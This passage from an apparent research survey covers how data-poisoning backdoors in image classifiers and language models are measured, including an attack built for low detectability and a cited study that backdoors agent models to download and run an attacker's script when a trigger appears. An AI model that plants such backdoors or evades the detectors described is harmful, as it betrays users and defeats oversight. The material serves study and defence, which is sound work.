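Suppose again that β = 0.1 and b = 0.9, but that triggered inputs already make up 9% of clean data. Triggered inputs are then equally common in both tasks, so only their labels can differ, and the distance is exactly Sβb = 0.09S. If the attacker changes the labels of all triggered inputs, S = 1 and the distance is 0.09, slightly more than for a trigger that never occurs naturally. Choosing a natural-looking trigger therefore doesn't by itself reduce the distance.

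### Comparing attacks with different targets

The distance also depends on how many inputs the attacker wants to affect. With β = 0.1 and a trigger that never occurs naturally, an attack on one of ten equal classes has a distance of 0.0099, compared with 0.083 for an attack on nine. To remove most of this difference, Tang and colleagues divide by b. They call a backdoor an α-backdoor if

d = α × b

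The two attacks then have α values of 0.099 and 0.092, and the ratio α/β is close to 1 for both.

These quantities are hard to measure on photographs because nobody knows the probability of a given photograph. Estimating the probabilities by counting identical images doesn't help, because the empirical distributions of two clean collections with no photograph in common have a total variation distance of 1, even if the collections come from the same camera.

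Tang and colleagues point out that a neural network can approximate the best h. An analyst trains a classifier to output numbers near 1 for examples of the primary task and near 0 for examples of the backdoor task, then compares its average outputs on fresh examples of each. Because the distance is the largest difference that any h can achieve, a particular classifier cannot overestimate it, apart from sampling error.

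In the example with a distance of 0.083, a classifier that recognises every triggered input and raises no false alarms gives an estimate of 0.083. One that recognises only half of the triggered inputs gives 0.041, and one that has learned nothing gives 0. A low estimate can therefore mean that the distributions are close or that the classifier is weak. The test examples must be ones the classifier was not trained on, because a network that has memorised its training examples could separate them perfectly and give an estimate of 1.

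In their experiments, Tang and colleagues instead estimated α by comparing the outputs of a benign and a backdoored model on triggered images, and estimated κ with a generative network that approximates how likely each image is. Their results therefore depend on how well all three networks were trained.

### Existing attacks and detectability

Tang and colleagues measured five existing attacks and their own attack, TSA, which they designed to have a small backdoor distance. On CIFAR-10, each attack made the model misclassify images from one class as another. The attacker used 500 poisoned images at β = 0.1, a tenth of the 5,000 images in the source class, and 25 at β = 0.005.

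They also tested how well each of six detection methods could separate 200 backdoored models from 200 benign ones. They define detectability as 2 × |accuracy − 0.5|, using the accuracy of the best method, so guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. The first two columns of results are for β = 0.1.

| Attack | α/β | Detectability | Attack success, 500 poisoned images | Attack success, 25 poisoned images |
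|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.98 | 1.00 | 99.97% | 38.85% |
| SIG (clean-label) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 98.10% | 9.88% |
| WB (makes internal features look normal) | 0.67 | 0.72 | 83.38% | 7.69% |
| CB (combines ordinary images) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 86.69% | 45.92% |
| IAB (different trigger for each image) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 98.09% | 20.13% |
| TSA | 0.37 | 0.27 | 99.85% | 79.07% |

The clean-label attack is as far from clean data as BadNets is. Keeping the labels plausible to a human doesn't make triggered images more common in clean data, and the trained model still gives them the attacker's label. Tang and colleagues' own upper limit for α/β is about 0.99 here, so the values of 1.00 are slightly too high and their second decimal place isn't reliable.

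Across all six attacks and four image datasets, α/β and detectability had a correlation of 0.98 and differed by 0.045 on average. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because the 24 results form three groups. Four attacks score at least 0.92 on both measures on every dataset, WB scores between 0.6 and 0.75, and TSA scores between 0.15 and 0.45. Within the WB group and within the TSA group, a larger distance doesn't go with higher detectability, though four results per group are too few to show much.

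In a second, more convincing experiment, Tang and colleagues adjusted TSA to produce nine different backdoor distances on CIFAR-10. They again found a correlation of 0.98 with detectability, this time using the two detection methods that had worked best against TSA.

The close numerical match also depends on dividing by β and b. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the backdoor distance itself is only about 0.01, yet the best detector identified every model correctly. It could do so because it examined trained models, and training may have turned a small difference in the data into a large difference in behaviour.

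Tang and colleagues' theoretical case for the link is weaker than their experiments. They show that a large backdoor distance forces the benign and backdoored parameters apart, but not that a small distance keeps them close. Their result about internal features applies the inequality between d and W₁ to normal distributions, which have an infinite diameter.

Stealth and success may require different distances. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* describes a hypothesis by Xian and colleagues that a good attack places its backdoor data far from the clean data. WB's results fit this hypothesis, since its smaller distance came with low success with few poisoned images. But TSA had the smallest distance and the highest success with 25 images. However, Tang and colleagues let the attacker control training, and TSA uses that control, so its results don't show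 what an attacker who can only alter data could achieve.

### The learner, the order and amplification

The same poisoned data can have almost no effect or almost the largest possible effect, depending on the learner and the order of the data. Suppose the clean data are 10,000 zeros and an attacker changes 100 of them to ones. The total variation distance between the clean and poisoned data is 0.01. A learner that computes the average gets 0.01. Another starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each number in turn. If the ones come last, it ends at 0.99997. If they come first, the 9,900 zeros that follow bring it back to practically 0.

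The distance does limit how much a fixed model's risk can change. A loss between 0 and 1 is one of the functions h allowed in the supremum, so a fixed model's risk differs by at most ρ between μ_cl and μ_poi. Suppose the learner finds the model with the lowest risk on μ_poi. That risk is at most ρ above the lowest achievable clean risk, because the best clean model's risk is at most ρ higher on μ_poi than on μ_cl. The learned model's risk on μ_cl is at most ρ higher than on μ_poi, so its clean risk is at most 2ρ above the lowest achievable, or two percentage points in the running example.

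No similar limit applies to triggered inputs. Their distribution, μ_bd, can be at a distance of 1 from μ_cl, so the risk on them can change from 1 to 0 even when ρ is tiny.

Training can't increase total variation distance, so the distributions of models trained on clean and poisoned data are at most as far apart as the distributions of the datasets. But when the trigger never occurs naturally, this bound is already 0.63 if the dataset contains one poisoned image on average, and nearly 1, the maximum, if it contains 100, so it rules out very little for most attacks.

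Reese and colleagues make the backdoor distance depend on the trained models as well as the data. They extend the set of triggered inputs to include every input on which the backdoored and benign models disagree, such as an ordinary image that the backdoored model misclassifies as a side effect. This accounts for imperfect training, but the distance can change with the random seed even if the data stay the same.

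Bogdanov and colleagues apply total variation to the models' weights instead of the data. Their backdoor comes from the way the trainer generates the weights, so the distance between the clean and actual training data can be zero.

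## The clean comparison run and its random variation

Measurements on trained models depend on the random seed, unlike the distance between two data distributions. To isolate the effect of the poison, researchers do a clean comparison run with the same architecture, training budget, learning-rate schedule and evaluation data as the poisoned run. Two clean runs with different seeds also give different results, so a difference between one clean model and one poisoned model may be due to chance.

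### What takes the poison's place

If the attacker replaced examples, the clean run trains on the originals. If the attacker added examples, the clean run must either be shorter or train more on the clean examples. Language-model pretraining usually uses a fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words), so the clean run has ordinary text in place of the poison.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, or about 100 million tokens. A language model wrote the poisoned documents, which were about computing infrastructure, and the clean run had ordinary web pages in their place. The two runs therefore differ in topic and style as well as in the trigger. A third run on the same infrastructure documents without the attacker's rule would separate the effect of the trigger from the effects of topic and style.

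Some attacks change the training procedure as well as the data. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different training objective for the poisoned examples. The clean run for such an attack has to use the ordinary objective throughout, so the difference between the clean and poisoned runs measures the combined effect of the changed data and the changed objective.

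### Why two clean runs differ

Changing either the random initial parameters or the random data order alone is enough to cause most of the variation between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares language models with 300 million parameters, with five runs per setting. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would be about 0.0105.

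Hardware is another source of random variation. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In standard double precision, (1 + 10^16) − 10^16 gives 0, while 1 + (10^16 − 10^16) gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) notes that the result depends on the order in which they combine the parts. Users can force a fixed order on one type of processor, but not across types. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), models trained on different types of processor can have similar accuracy but very different predictions.

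Such tiny differences can grow during training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of an image network on CIFAR-10 with identical randomness, but changed a single weight in one of them. When they made the change at the start of training, the copies ended in separate low-loss regions, with higher loss on the straight line between their parameters. Small changes made after the first 0.5% of training had much less effect. Longer training doesn't remove the variation. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports similar variation in performance after 50 passes through CIFAR-10 and after 2,000.

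Random variation between runs can be larger than the effect under study. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a language model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or training recipe that they had measured. The low-scoring model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. A standard deviation describes such occasional failures poorly, so it is better to list every run's score.

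Part of the variation comes from the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) argues that networks trained with different seeds can have noticeably different scores on a finite test set even when their error on the whole distribution is nearly the same. A larger test set reduces this part of the variation, but measuring how much the models themselves differ requires more training runs.

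### Measuring the clean spread first

A researcher can account for the variation as follows:

1. Choose the training settings, evaluation data and measures before looking at the results.
2. Train several clean runs and several poisoned runs with different seeds.
3. Measure how much the clean runs differ from one another.
4. Report the difference between clean and poisoned runs alongside that spread.

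The table gives a hypothetical example with five seeds. Attack success is the share of triggered images from classes 1 to 9 that the model labels 0.

| Seed | Clean accuracy, clean run | Clean accuracy, poisoned run | Attack success, clean run | Attack success, poisoned run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 93.9% | 0.4% | 97.9% |
| 2 | 94.7% | 94.4% | 0.7% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 93.7% | 0.3% | 98.4% |
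| 4 | 94.4% | 94.1% | 0.6% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 94.5% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 98.0% |
| Mean | 94.3% | 94.1% | 0.5% | 98.0% |

Pairs of clean runs differ in accuracy by 0.44 percentage points on average and by at most 0.9. The poisoned runs are 0.2 points less accurate on average than the clean runs. If all ten runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change is −0.68 to +0.28 points, so the poison may have lowered accuracy, raised it slightly or left it unchanged.

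The result for attack success is much clearer, since every poisoned run scores far above every clean one. If the poison had no effect, the chance of all five poisoned runs scoring above all five clean ones would be 1 in 252.

Detecting a small change in accuracy takes many more runs. For a 90% chance of detecting a change Δ at the 5% significance level, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the formula

runs per side ≈ 2 × (3.24σ/Δ)²

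where σ is the standard deviation between runs. In the example, σ is about 0.33 points, so detecting a change of 0.2 points would take about 58 runs per side.

Even with five runs on each side, a comparison can show a difference that comes only from the random seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings and different seeds. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' learning curves differed with a p-value of 0.0016.

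The clean spread is essential for measures that can't be negative, such as the share of images on which two models disagree. Two clean models already disagree on some images, so a backdoored model's disagreement with a clean model should be compared with theirs rather than with zero. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that recent studies of how reinforcement learning changes language models internally don't make this kind of comparison.

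### Using the same seeds on both sides

Each seed was used for both a clean run and a poisoned run, which allows a more precise comparison. The changes in accuracy within each seed are −0.2, −0.3, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.1 points. Their mean is still −0.2, but the 95% confidence interval is now −0.32 to −0.08. In this example, seeds that give a better clean model also give a better poisoned one, and subtracting within each seed removes this shared variation.

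Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the general rule. With n seeds on each side, the variance of the estimated difference is

paired variance = independent variance − (2/n) × covariance of the clean and poisoned results

If the clean and backdoored results have the same standard deviation and correlation c, pairing the runs multiplies the variance of the difference between them by 1 − c. In the example, c is 0.96. Pairing has no effect on the variance when c is 0 and increases it when c is negative.

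With few seeds, pairing is a disadvantage even when the correlation is zero, because five differences give a less reliable estimate of the spread than ten independent results. If the poisoned accuracies in the table were reordered as 94.4%, 94.1%, 93.9%, 94.4% and 93.7%, the correlation would be about zero and the paired interval would be −0.79 to +0.39, wider than the unpaired one.

Sharma found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 in a simulated economy, where the seed seemed to determine which of a few tax regimes the simulation settled into. Poisoned training may behave differently. Kwok and colleagues found that changing one weight early in training is enough to make two runs diverge, and poison in the first few batches would change many. The paired runs may then soon have little in common. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) found almost no correlation between the scores of reinforcement-learning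 runs that shared only their initial network and early experience.

Pairing can still be useful after runs diverge, since runs with different parameters can have related scores. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the baseline language model's average score varied from 54.0 to 54.5 over three seeds, but the gain from an extra training stage varied only from 1.7 to 1.9 points. But on a grammar test in the same experiment, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. Kwok and colleagues found fine-tuning generally more stable than training from scratch, so pairing may work better for fine-tuning. They also found that longer pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

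Pairing also requires the seed to control the same things in both runs. Adding 100 images to a dataset of 10,000 usually changes the shuffled order of all the others, even with the same seed. If altered images replace their originals instead, each can keep its original's place in the order.

It also helps to use separate seeds for the initial parameters, the data order and the choice of examples to poison. Lelle used a single seed for all three. With around 22 poisoned examples, attack success varied widely between seeds, and Lelle attributes this to the examples each seed selected. But the initial parameters and data order also changed, so the experiment can't separate their effects. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) used the seed to change the initial parameters but not the data order, and therefore calls its reported spread a lower bound.

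### Subtracting the clean model's attack success

In the hypothetical example, also counting images of class 0, the target class, would raise the clean runs' attack success from 0.5% to about 10%. This is probably also why Esfandiari and colleagues report 10.0% on CIFAR-10 without any poison. *BITE* (2022), a paper on attacks against text classifiers, leaves out the target class, as Guo and colleagues do.

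Leaving out the target class isn't always enough, because the trigger itself can cause a clean model to misclassify inputs. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared clean and poisoned text classifiers on the same triggered texts. Some triggers were words inserted into the text, and others were a writing style in which the attacker rewrote it. The table gives three of the paper's results for BERT, a widely used language model.

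| Trigger and task | Attack success, clean model | Attack success, poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word, film reviews | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 points |
| Biblical style, film reviews | 79.98% | 94.70% | 14.72 points |
| Poetic style, hate speech | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.49 points |

Shen and colleagues propose measuring attack strength by the absolute value of this difference. They say the clean rates are high because rewriting can produce text unlike anything in the training data, or can change the meaning so that the attacker's label becomes correct.

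The difference has an upper limit. In the biblical-style attack, the clean model already scored within 20 points of the maximum, and the attack gained most of those points. Taking the absolute value also makes chance differences always count as positive attack strength, so they can't cancel out over several runs. The hate-speech result comes from only one clean and one poisoned model, so it could easily be due to chance.

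### Measuring backdoors in agents

Hu and colleagues had to make these choices in an experiment that needed much more compute. They pretrained language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained each one to act as an agent that issues computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's script when it encountered a trigger, which was either a rare string of punctuation or a file path containing "anthropic".

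For each model size, they combined the two triggers with two ways of writing the poison and trained three seeds of each combination. This gives twelve poisoned runs per size at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, but only one clean run. Their runs at lower poisoning rates also have one seed each. They probably used single runs because pretraining takes so much compute. One 4-billion-parameter model took 4.5 days on 16 processors.

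Hu and colleagues report the lowest and highest of the three results instead of a confidence interval. If the runs are independent, this range has a 75% chance of containing the true median and a 50% chance of containing the result of a fourth run. Some of their graphs also combine different triggers or kinds of poison, so the ranges there include differences between attacks.

To check for false positives, Hu and colleagues gave triggered prompts to the clean models and prompts without a trigger to the poisoned ones. The clean models never produced the attacker's command. After the later training stages, the poisoned models didn't produce it on 300 ordinary command-line requests either. On the tasks used to test the punctuation trigger, they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples when a harmless identifier replaced the trigger. This check isolates the trigger's effect because the rest of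 the prompt stays the same. Hu and colleagues don't report a matching check for the file-path trigger, such as the same requests with another company's name in the path.

Their main measure of attack success counts a prompt as a success if at least one of its 32 samples contains the command. By that measure, up to 1.0% of prompts with the harmless identifier were false positives. This rate, rather than the 0.06% rate for individual samples, is comparable to their attack success rates.

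One clean run per size is enough to show that a clean model almost never produces the command, because the command contains a web address chosen by the attacker, which a clean model is very unlikely to produce whatever its seed.

A single clean run isn't enough to judge small changes in ordinary performance, because it gives no estimate of the variation between clean runs. A researcher could borrow the standard deviation of the poisoned runs, assuming that the poison doesn't change it. With one clean and three poisoned runs, a difference would then have to be about five standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. Using all twelve poisoned runs reduces this to about 2.4. Even unlimited poisoned runs would reduce it only to about 2, because the single clean run could still be unusually good or bad.

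### Substitutes for a clean dataset

A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't train the matching clean run, but can instead train reference models on trusted data for the same task. Lelle did this with adapters, small sets of weights added to a fixed language model, and set the alarm threshold at the highest score among four clean adapters. None of those four can exceed the threshold, but a fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a 1 in 5 chance of doing so.

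The method also assumes that the reference and suspect adapters have the same design. Lelle used adapters of rank 16 (rank is a measure of an adapter's capacity) to set a threshold for a statistic of the weights. That threshold missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

Published training runs can show how much clean models normally vary. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) studied fifty pretraining runs across five model sizes and found mostly consistent behaviour with a few outliers. Using these runs as a reference assumes that their training data was clean and that the suspect model has a similar design and training procedure.

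A defender can also repeat only the end of training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports three repeats of the last 10% of a run on different data, with average scores of 55.5, 55.6 and 55.7. This spread probably underestimates the variation between full runs, since late changes cause less divergence. If the first 90% of training contained poison, all three repeats could inherit the backdoor. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating random variation from how much scores fluctuate over the last saved versions of a single run. This takes even less compute, but it doesn't show what score a clean model would have had.

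Other defences look for signs of a backdoor without using clean examples. Cao and colleagues describe one, Elijah, for models that generate images by gradually removing noise. It assumes that a backdoor causes detectable differences in the noise-removal process.

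## How far the parameters move

The most direct way to compare a clean run with a poisoned run is to compare their final parameters. The usual measure is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding parameters. It requires no test data, but parameters matter only through the function they produce, and the distance can be a poor guide to how much that function has changed.

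The two-weight example of spare capacity shows that the distance between parameters doesn't reliably measure how much behavior changes. The clean rule has weights (1, 0) and the backdoored rule has weights (1, 2), so the distance between them is 2. The weights (10, 0) are at a distance of 9 from the clean ones, yet they give every input the same label as the clean rule.

### Reordered units and diverging runs

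In a neural network, even the order of the units affects the distance. Consider a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = 2 × max(0, 3x) + 5 × max(0, −x)

For example, a network with two units might have parameters 3 and −1 inside the units and 2 and 5 outside them. Swapping the units moves the parameters from (3, −1, 2, 5) to (−1, 3, 5, 2), a distance of √50, or about 7.1, but the output stays the same for every x. The units in a layer of ten can be ordered in more than three million ways.

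Another measure, the loss barrier, is the largest amount by which the loss along the straight line between two sets of parameters exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its two ends. Reordering distorts this measure too. The midpoint of the two lists above, (1, 1, 3.5, 3.5), is a network that outputs 0 at x = −1, where both original networks output 5.

If two runs differed mainly in the order of their units, reordering one network's units to best match the other's should remove the barrier. Kwok and colleagues tried this on pairs of image networks that were identical until a tiny change early in training. Reordering didn't lower the barriers at all. The networks' internal activations also differed more when the barriers were higher. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the runs probably learned different functions, though they can't rule out that a better matching method would lower the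 barriers.

A larger distance was usually associated with a higher barrier for these image networks, but the two had little or no correlation for fine-tuned language models. So if an attacker plants a backdoor by fine-tuning, the distance from a clean model may not even show whether the two models are in the same low-loss region.

The comparison is easier for convex learners such as logistic regression, whose loss surface has no separate valleys. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, tracked two properties of such classifiers as they learned a backdoor. One is the length of the weight vector. The other is

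ν = ½ × (1 − cosine of the angle between the clean and poisoned weights)

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. In the two-weight example, ν is 0.28 for the backdoored rule and 0 for the harmless weights (10, 0).

In experiments by Cinà and colleagues, the weight vectors of linear classifiers grew longer as the classifiers learned the backdoor, and the weights for the image corner containing the trigger became large. Some more flexible classifiers learned the backdoor without much change in the length of their weight vectors. Cinà and colleagues don't apply these measures to deep networks, where the effect of a weight depends on its layer.

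### The shift at low poisoning rates

If the learner reaches a well-behaved minimum, a short calculation gives the direction and size of the shift. Let L_cl(θ) be the expected loss on clean examples and L_bd(θ) the expected loss on poisoned ones. At a poisoning rate of ρ, the learner minimises

L_ρ(θ) = (1 − ρ) L_cl(θ) + ρ L_bd(θ)

Let θ_0 be the clean minimum and θ_ρ the nearby minimum of L_ρ. The gradient of L_ρ at θ_ρ must be zero:

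(1 − ρ) ∇L_cl(θ_ρ) + ρ ∇L_bd(θ_ρ) = 0

For small ρ, θ_ρ is close to θ_0, so two approximations are possible. The clean gradient is zero at θ_0 and grows in proportion to the distance from it, so it is about H(θ_ρ − θ_0). Here H is the Hessian of L_cl at θ_0, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The poisoned gradient is about g, its value at θ_0. Leaving out terms of order ρ² gives

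H(θ_ρ − θ_0) + ρg = 0

θ_ρ − θ_0 = −ρH⁻¹g

The parameters therefore move in directions that reduce the loss on poisoned examples, and they move farthest where the clean loss is flattest.

The clean loss has no slope at θ_0, so its increase depends on its curvature:

L_cl(θ_ρ) − L_cl(θ_0) ≈ ½(θ_ρ − θ_0)ᵀH(θ_ρ − θ_0) = ½ρ² gᵀH⁻¹g

Halder and colleagues prove this quadratic law, and their version also allows the clean risk to use a different loss from training. If G is the Hessian of the clean risk at θ_0, the clean risk increases by ½ρ² gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g.

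In a one-parameter example with L_cl = ½θ² and L_bd = ½(θ − 1)², the clean loss has its minimum at 0 and the poisoned loss at 1. Here H = 1 and g = −1, so the shift is ρ. At ρ = 0.01, the parameter moves from 0 to 0.01 and the clean loss rises by ½ × 0.01² = 0.00005. The poisoned loss falls from 0.5 to 0.49005, a drop about 200 times as large as the rise in clean loss. The drop is roughly proportional to ρ and the rise to ρ², so the ratio of drop to rise increases as ρ gets smaller.

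### When the formula fails

The result depends on these assumptions:

- The losses are smooth near θ_0. Halder and colleagues assume that they are analytic. The losses |θ| and |θ − 1| have corners, and with them the minimum stays at exactly 0 for every ρ below ½.
- The clean optimum is nondegenerate, meaning that the gradient is zero there and the loss curves upwards in every direction. Otherwise H has no inverse.
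- The poisoning rate is small enough for the neglected terms not to matter. How small it must be depends on H and on the poisoned loss.
- Training reaches the minimum near θ_0. A deep network may instead end up in a different low-loss region, and the formula doesn't describe the distance between regions.
- For the quadratic law, θ_0 also minimises the clean risk used for evaluation.

The last assumption often fails when training stops early. Suppose the clean run in the example stops at 0.1 instead of 0, and the poison again adds 0.01. The clean loss then rises by 0.00105, which is 21 times the earlier increase. If the clean run stops at −0.1, the same shift lowers the clean loss by 0.00095. Both changes are roughly proportional to ρ. Halder and colleagues also observed non-quadratic growth in language-model pretraining and showed that data with rare, extreme examples can cause it.

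The standard backdoor can violate the second assumption. Suppose the trigger is a bright pixel that is always 0 in clean images, and a linear model multiplies it by a weight w. Changing w doesn't affect the model's output on clean images, so the clean loss is flat in that direction. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)w², which discourages large weights, makes it curve. If the poisoned loss is ½(w − 1)² plus the same penalty, the first-order formula gives w = ρ/λ, while the exact minimum is w = ρ/(ρ + λ). At ρ = 0.01, the two compare as follows.

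| Penalty λ | Predicted weight | Exact weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 0 | Undefined | 1 |

The formula is accurate only when ρ is much smaller than λ. Without a penalty, any amount of poison moves the weight to 1. The model doesn't use this weight on clean images, so even this shift doesn't change its output on them.

### Influence functions and backdoor learning curves

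Influence functions apply the same approximation to a single training example. They estimate how a model would change if that example had slightly more weight in training. With n training examples, adding one example z shifts the parameters by about

−(1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z at θ_0. Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on a test input gives the estimated change in that input's loss.

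The estimate for several examples is the sum of their individual estimates, so it is too large when the actual effect levels off. In the trigger-pixel example with λ = 0.001, the estimated weight for one poisoned image among 10,000 is 0.1, close to the exact value of 0.091. For 100 poisoned images, the estimate is 10, but the exact value is 0.91.

Cinà and colleagues used influence functions to measure how quickly a classifier learns a backdoor. They keep the poisoned examples fixed and gradually increase their weight β from 0 to 1, with the learner minimising

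clean loss + β × poisoned loss + λ × penalty

A backdoor learning curve shows the loss on triggered test inputs, with the attacker's label counted as correct, as a function of β. Its slope at β = 0 is the sum of the influences of all the poisoned training examples on all the triggered test inputs. If the slope is steep and negative, even a small weight on the poison teaches the classifier the trigger. Cinà and colleagues convert the slope to a score between −1 and 1:

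score = −(2/π) × arctan(slope)

A slope of 0 gives a score of 0, a slope of −1 gives 0.5, and a slope of −100 gives 0.994.

The experiments tested convex classifiers on pairs of classes, such as sevens and ones, with 1,500 training images for each pair. The curves fell faster when there was more poison, when the trigger was larger or more visible, and when the penalty was weaker. In some settings, the classifier did well on clean images but hardly learned the backdoor, though there were fewer such settings when the trigger was stronger. Similarly, in the trigger-pixel example, a penalty of 1 keeps the trigger's weight below 0.01. For convex classifiers, the slope of the curve can help a user choose a penalty without retraining on poisoned data for every candidate.

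The score is less useful for deep networks. The formula is unstable there, so Cinà and colleagues trained networks at β = 0 and at a small positive β and used the difference in loss. For a ResNet-18 fine-tuned for ten epochs, the score at β = 0.01 was 0.9955 with both 5% and 15% poison, but the attack success rates at full weight were 41.6% and 88.0%. The slopes are about the same even before the arctangent compresses them into a narrow range near 1. How quickly a network starts to learn a backdoor therefore doesn't determine how well it eventually learns it.

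### A single step to the attacker's label

*Poisoning distance*, a measure from *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, requires no poisoned run. It applies to targeted attacks on a single input x_t. Let y_p be the label that the attacker wants, w_c the clean parameters and g_t the gradient at w_c of the loss on x_t with label y_p. The poisoning distance is

δ = the smallest η > 0 for which the model with parameters w_c − ηg_t gives x_t the label y_p

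A search over step sizes finds δ, the value at which the label changes. In the two-weight example, the clean rule gives the input (−1, 0) a score of −1. The gradient of the logistic loss for the label +1 has length 0.73, so the label changes at a step size of 1/0.73, or about 1.37, but the weights move a distance of only 1. Despite its name, δ is therefore a step size, and the distance moved also depends on the length of the gradient.

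An attacker normally can't take this step, because the training data would have to produce exactly that change in the parameters. The idea is that if a small step is enough, poisoning the data will probably be easy too. The paper leaves out backdoor attacks because their difficulty depends largely on the trigger.

The paper has two other main measures. The first, *ergodic prediction accuracy*, is the average correctness over training passes and random starts described earlier, and it doesn't depend on which label the attacker wants. The second, τ, estimates how much poison the attack needs, using a theorem about how much poison could make training settle at the parameters reached by the single step. Other parameters might also give x_t the attacker's label and require less poison, so τ isn't a strict lower limit for a successful attack.

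Tests of these measures used 72,000 attacks on CIFAR-10, each poisoning 1% of the training images. The targets in each class were the 50 test images with the highest prediction accuracy and the 50 with the lowest. Attacks on aeroplane images succeeded 47.28% of the time in the high-accuracy group and 93.83% in the low-accuracy group.

These groups are the two extremes, and prediction accuracy was much worse at predicting attack success on ordinary images. For 200 randomly chosen aeroplane images, its correlation with success was −0.14 under the same attack method, which explains only about 2% of the variation, and −0.51 under another. The measure failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In one test there, attacks succeeded 66% of the time on the images with the highest prediction accuracy and only 25% on those with the lowest, the reverse of the expected pattern. The researchers suggest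 that 500 training images per class were too few for the network to learn the classes well.

The test of δ and τ used the attacker's labels that were hardest and easiest to produce for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It left out cases where the clean model already gave the attacker's label. Both measures should be higher for the harder label. The average δ was higher for every class except cats and horses, and the average τ was higher for every class except dogs and horses. Random guessing would get at least eight of the ten classes right about 5% of the time.

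The differences between averages were also small compared with the variation between images. For aeroplanes, δ averaged 0.119 for the hardest label and 0.105 for the easiest, with standard deviations of 0.042 and 0.030. Among images with similar prediction accuracy, δ and τ still separated easy attacks from hard ones, so they add some information beyond that accuracy.

### Intervals for every possible run

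Unlike these measures, a certificate bounds the effect an attacker could have, because it covers every dataset that a permitted set of changes could produce. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates an interval for each parameter that contains its value after training on any of these datasets. The intervals are guaranteed to be valid, whereas influence functions can be inaccurate for non-convex models, according to the paper. The guarantee holds for one set of initial parameters, one data order and one choice of training settings.

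At the start, every interval contains only the known initial value. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Calculate intervals for the model's outputs, given the current intervals for the parameters.
2. Work backwards through the model to get an interval for each example's gradient.
3. Find the lowest and highest possible average gradient for the batch if the attacker alters up to k examples.
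4. Use these limits to update each parameter's interval.

If the attacker can substitute any example they choose, its gradient could be arbitrarily large. The training procedure must therefore clip gradients, cutting off each coordinate at a fixed limit.

Suppose the limit is 1, the batch has 100 examples, the step size is 0.1 and the attacker substitutes one example. The substitution can change a coordinate of that example's gradient by at most 2, from −1 to 1. This changes the batch average by at most 2/100 = 0.02, so the substitution shifts the corresponding parameter by at most 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 in the first step.

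In later steps, the intervals can widen even without more poison. For a parameter with the loss ½(θ − y)² and a step size of 0.1, each step changes θ to 0.9θ + 0.1y, so the gap between two starting values shrinks by 10%. But interval arithmetic treats θ and its gradient θ − y as independent. It combines the largest θ with the smallest gradient and the smallest θ with the largest gradient, so the interval grows by 10%. After 20 steps, the true gap is 0.12 times its original size, but the interval is 6.7 times its original width. Clipping slows this growth once the gradients reach the limit.

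The intervals are too wide for two more reasons. The method finds the worst k examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker has to choose the same k examples for all of them. It also lets the attacker alter k examples in every batch, even if the budget is only k for the whole dataset.

Sosnin and colleagues compared the intervals with tighter bounds from mixed-integer programming. This method describes training as a set of equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable can, for instance, be 1 if the attacker alters an example and 0 otherwise. A solver then searches for the lowest and highest possible values of each parameter.

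The test model had ten parameters and 128 training examples, and the attacker could flip one label. The table gives the total width of the ten intervals after 14 training steps.

| Method | Steps analysed together | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Mixed-integer | 1 | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Mixed-integer | 5 | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Mixed-integer | All 14 | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

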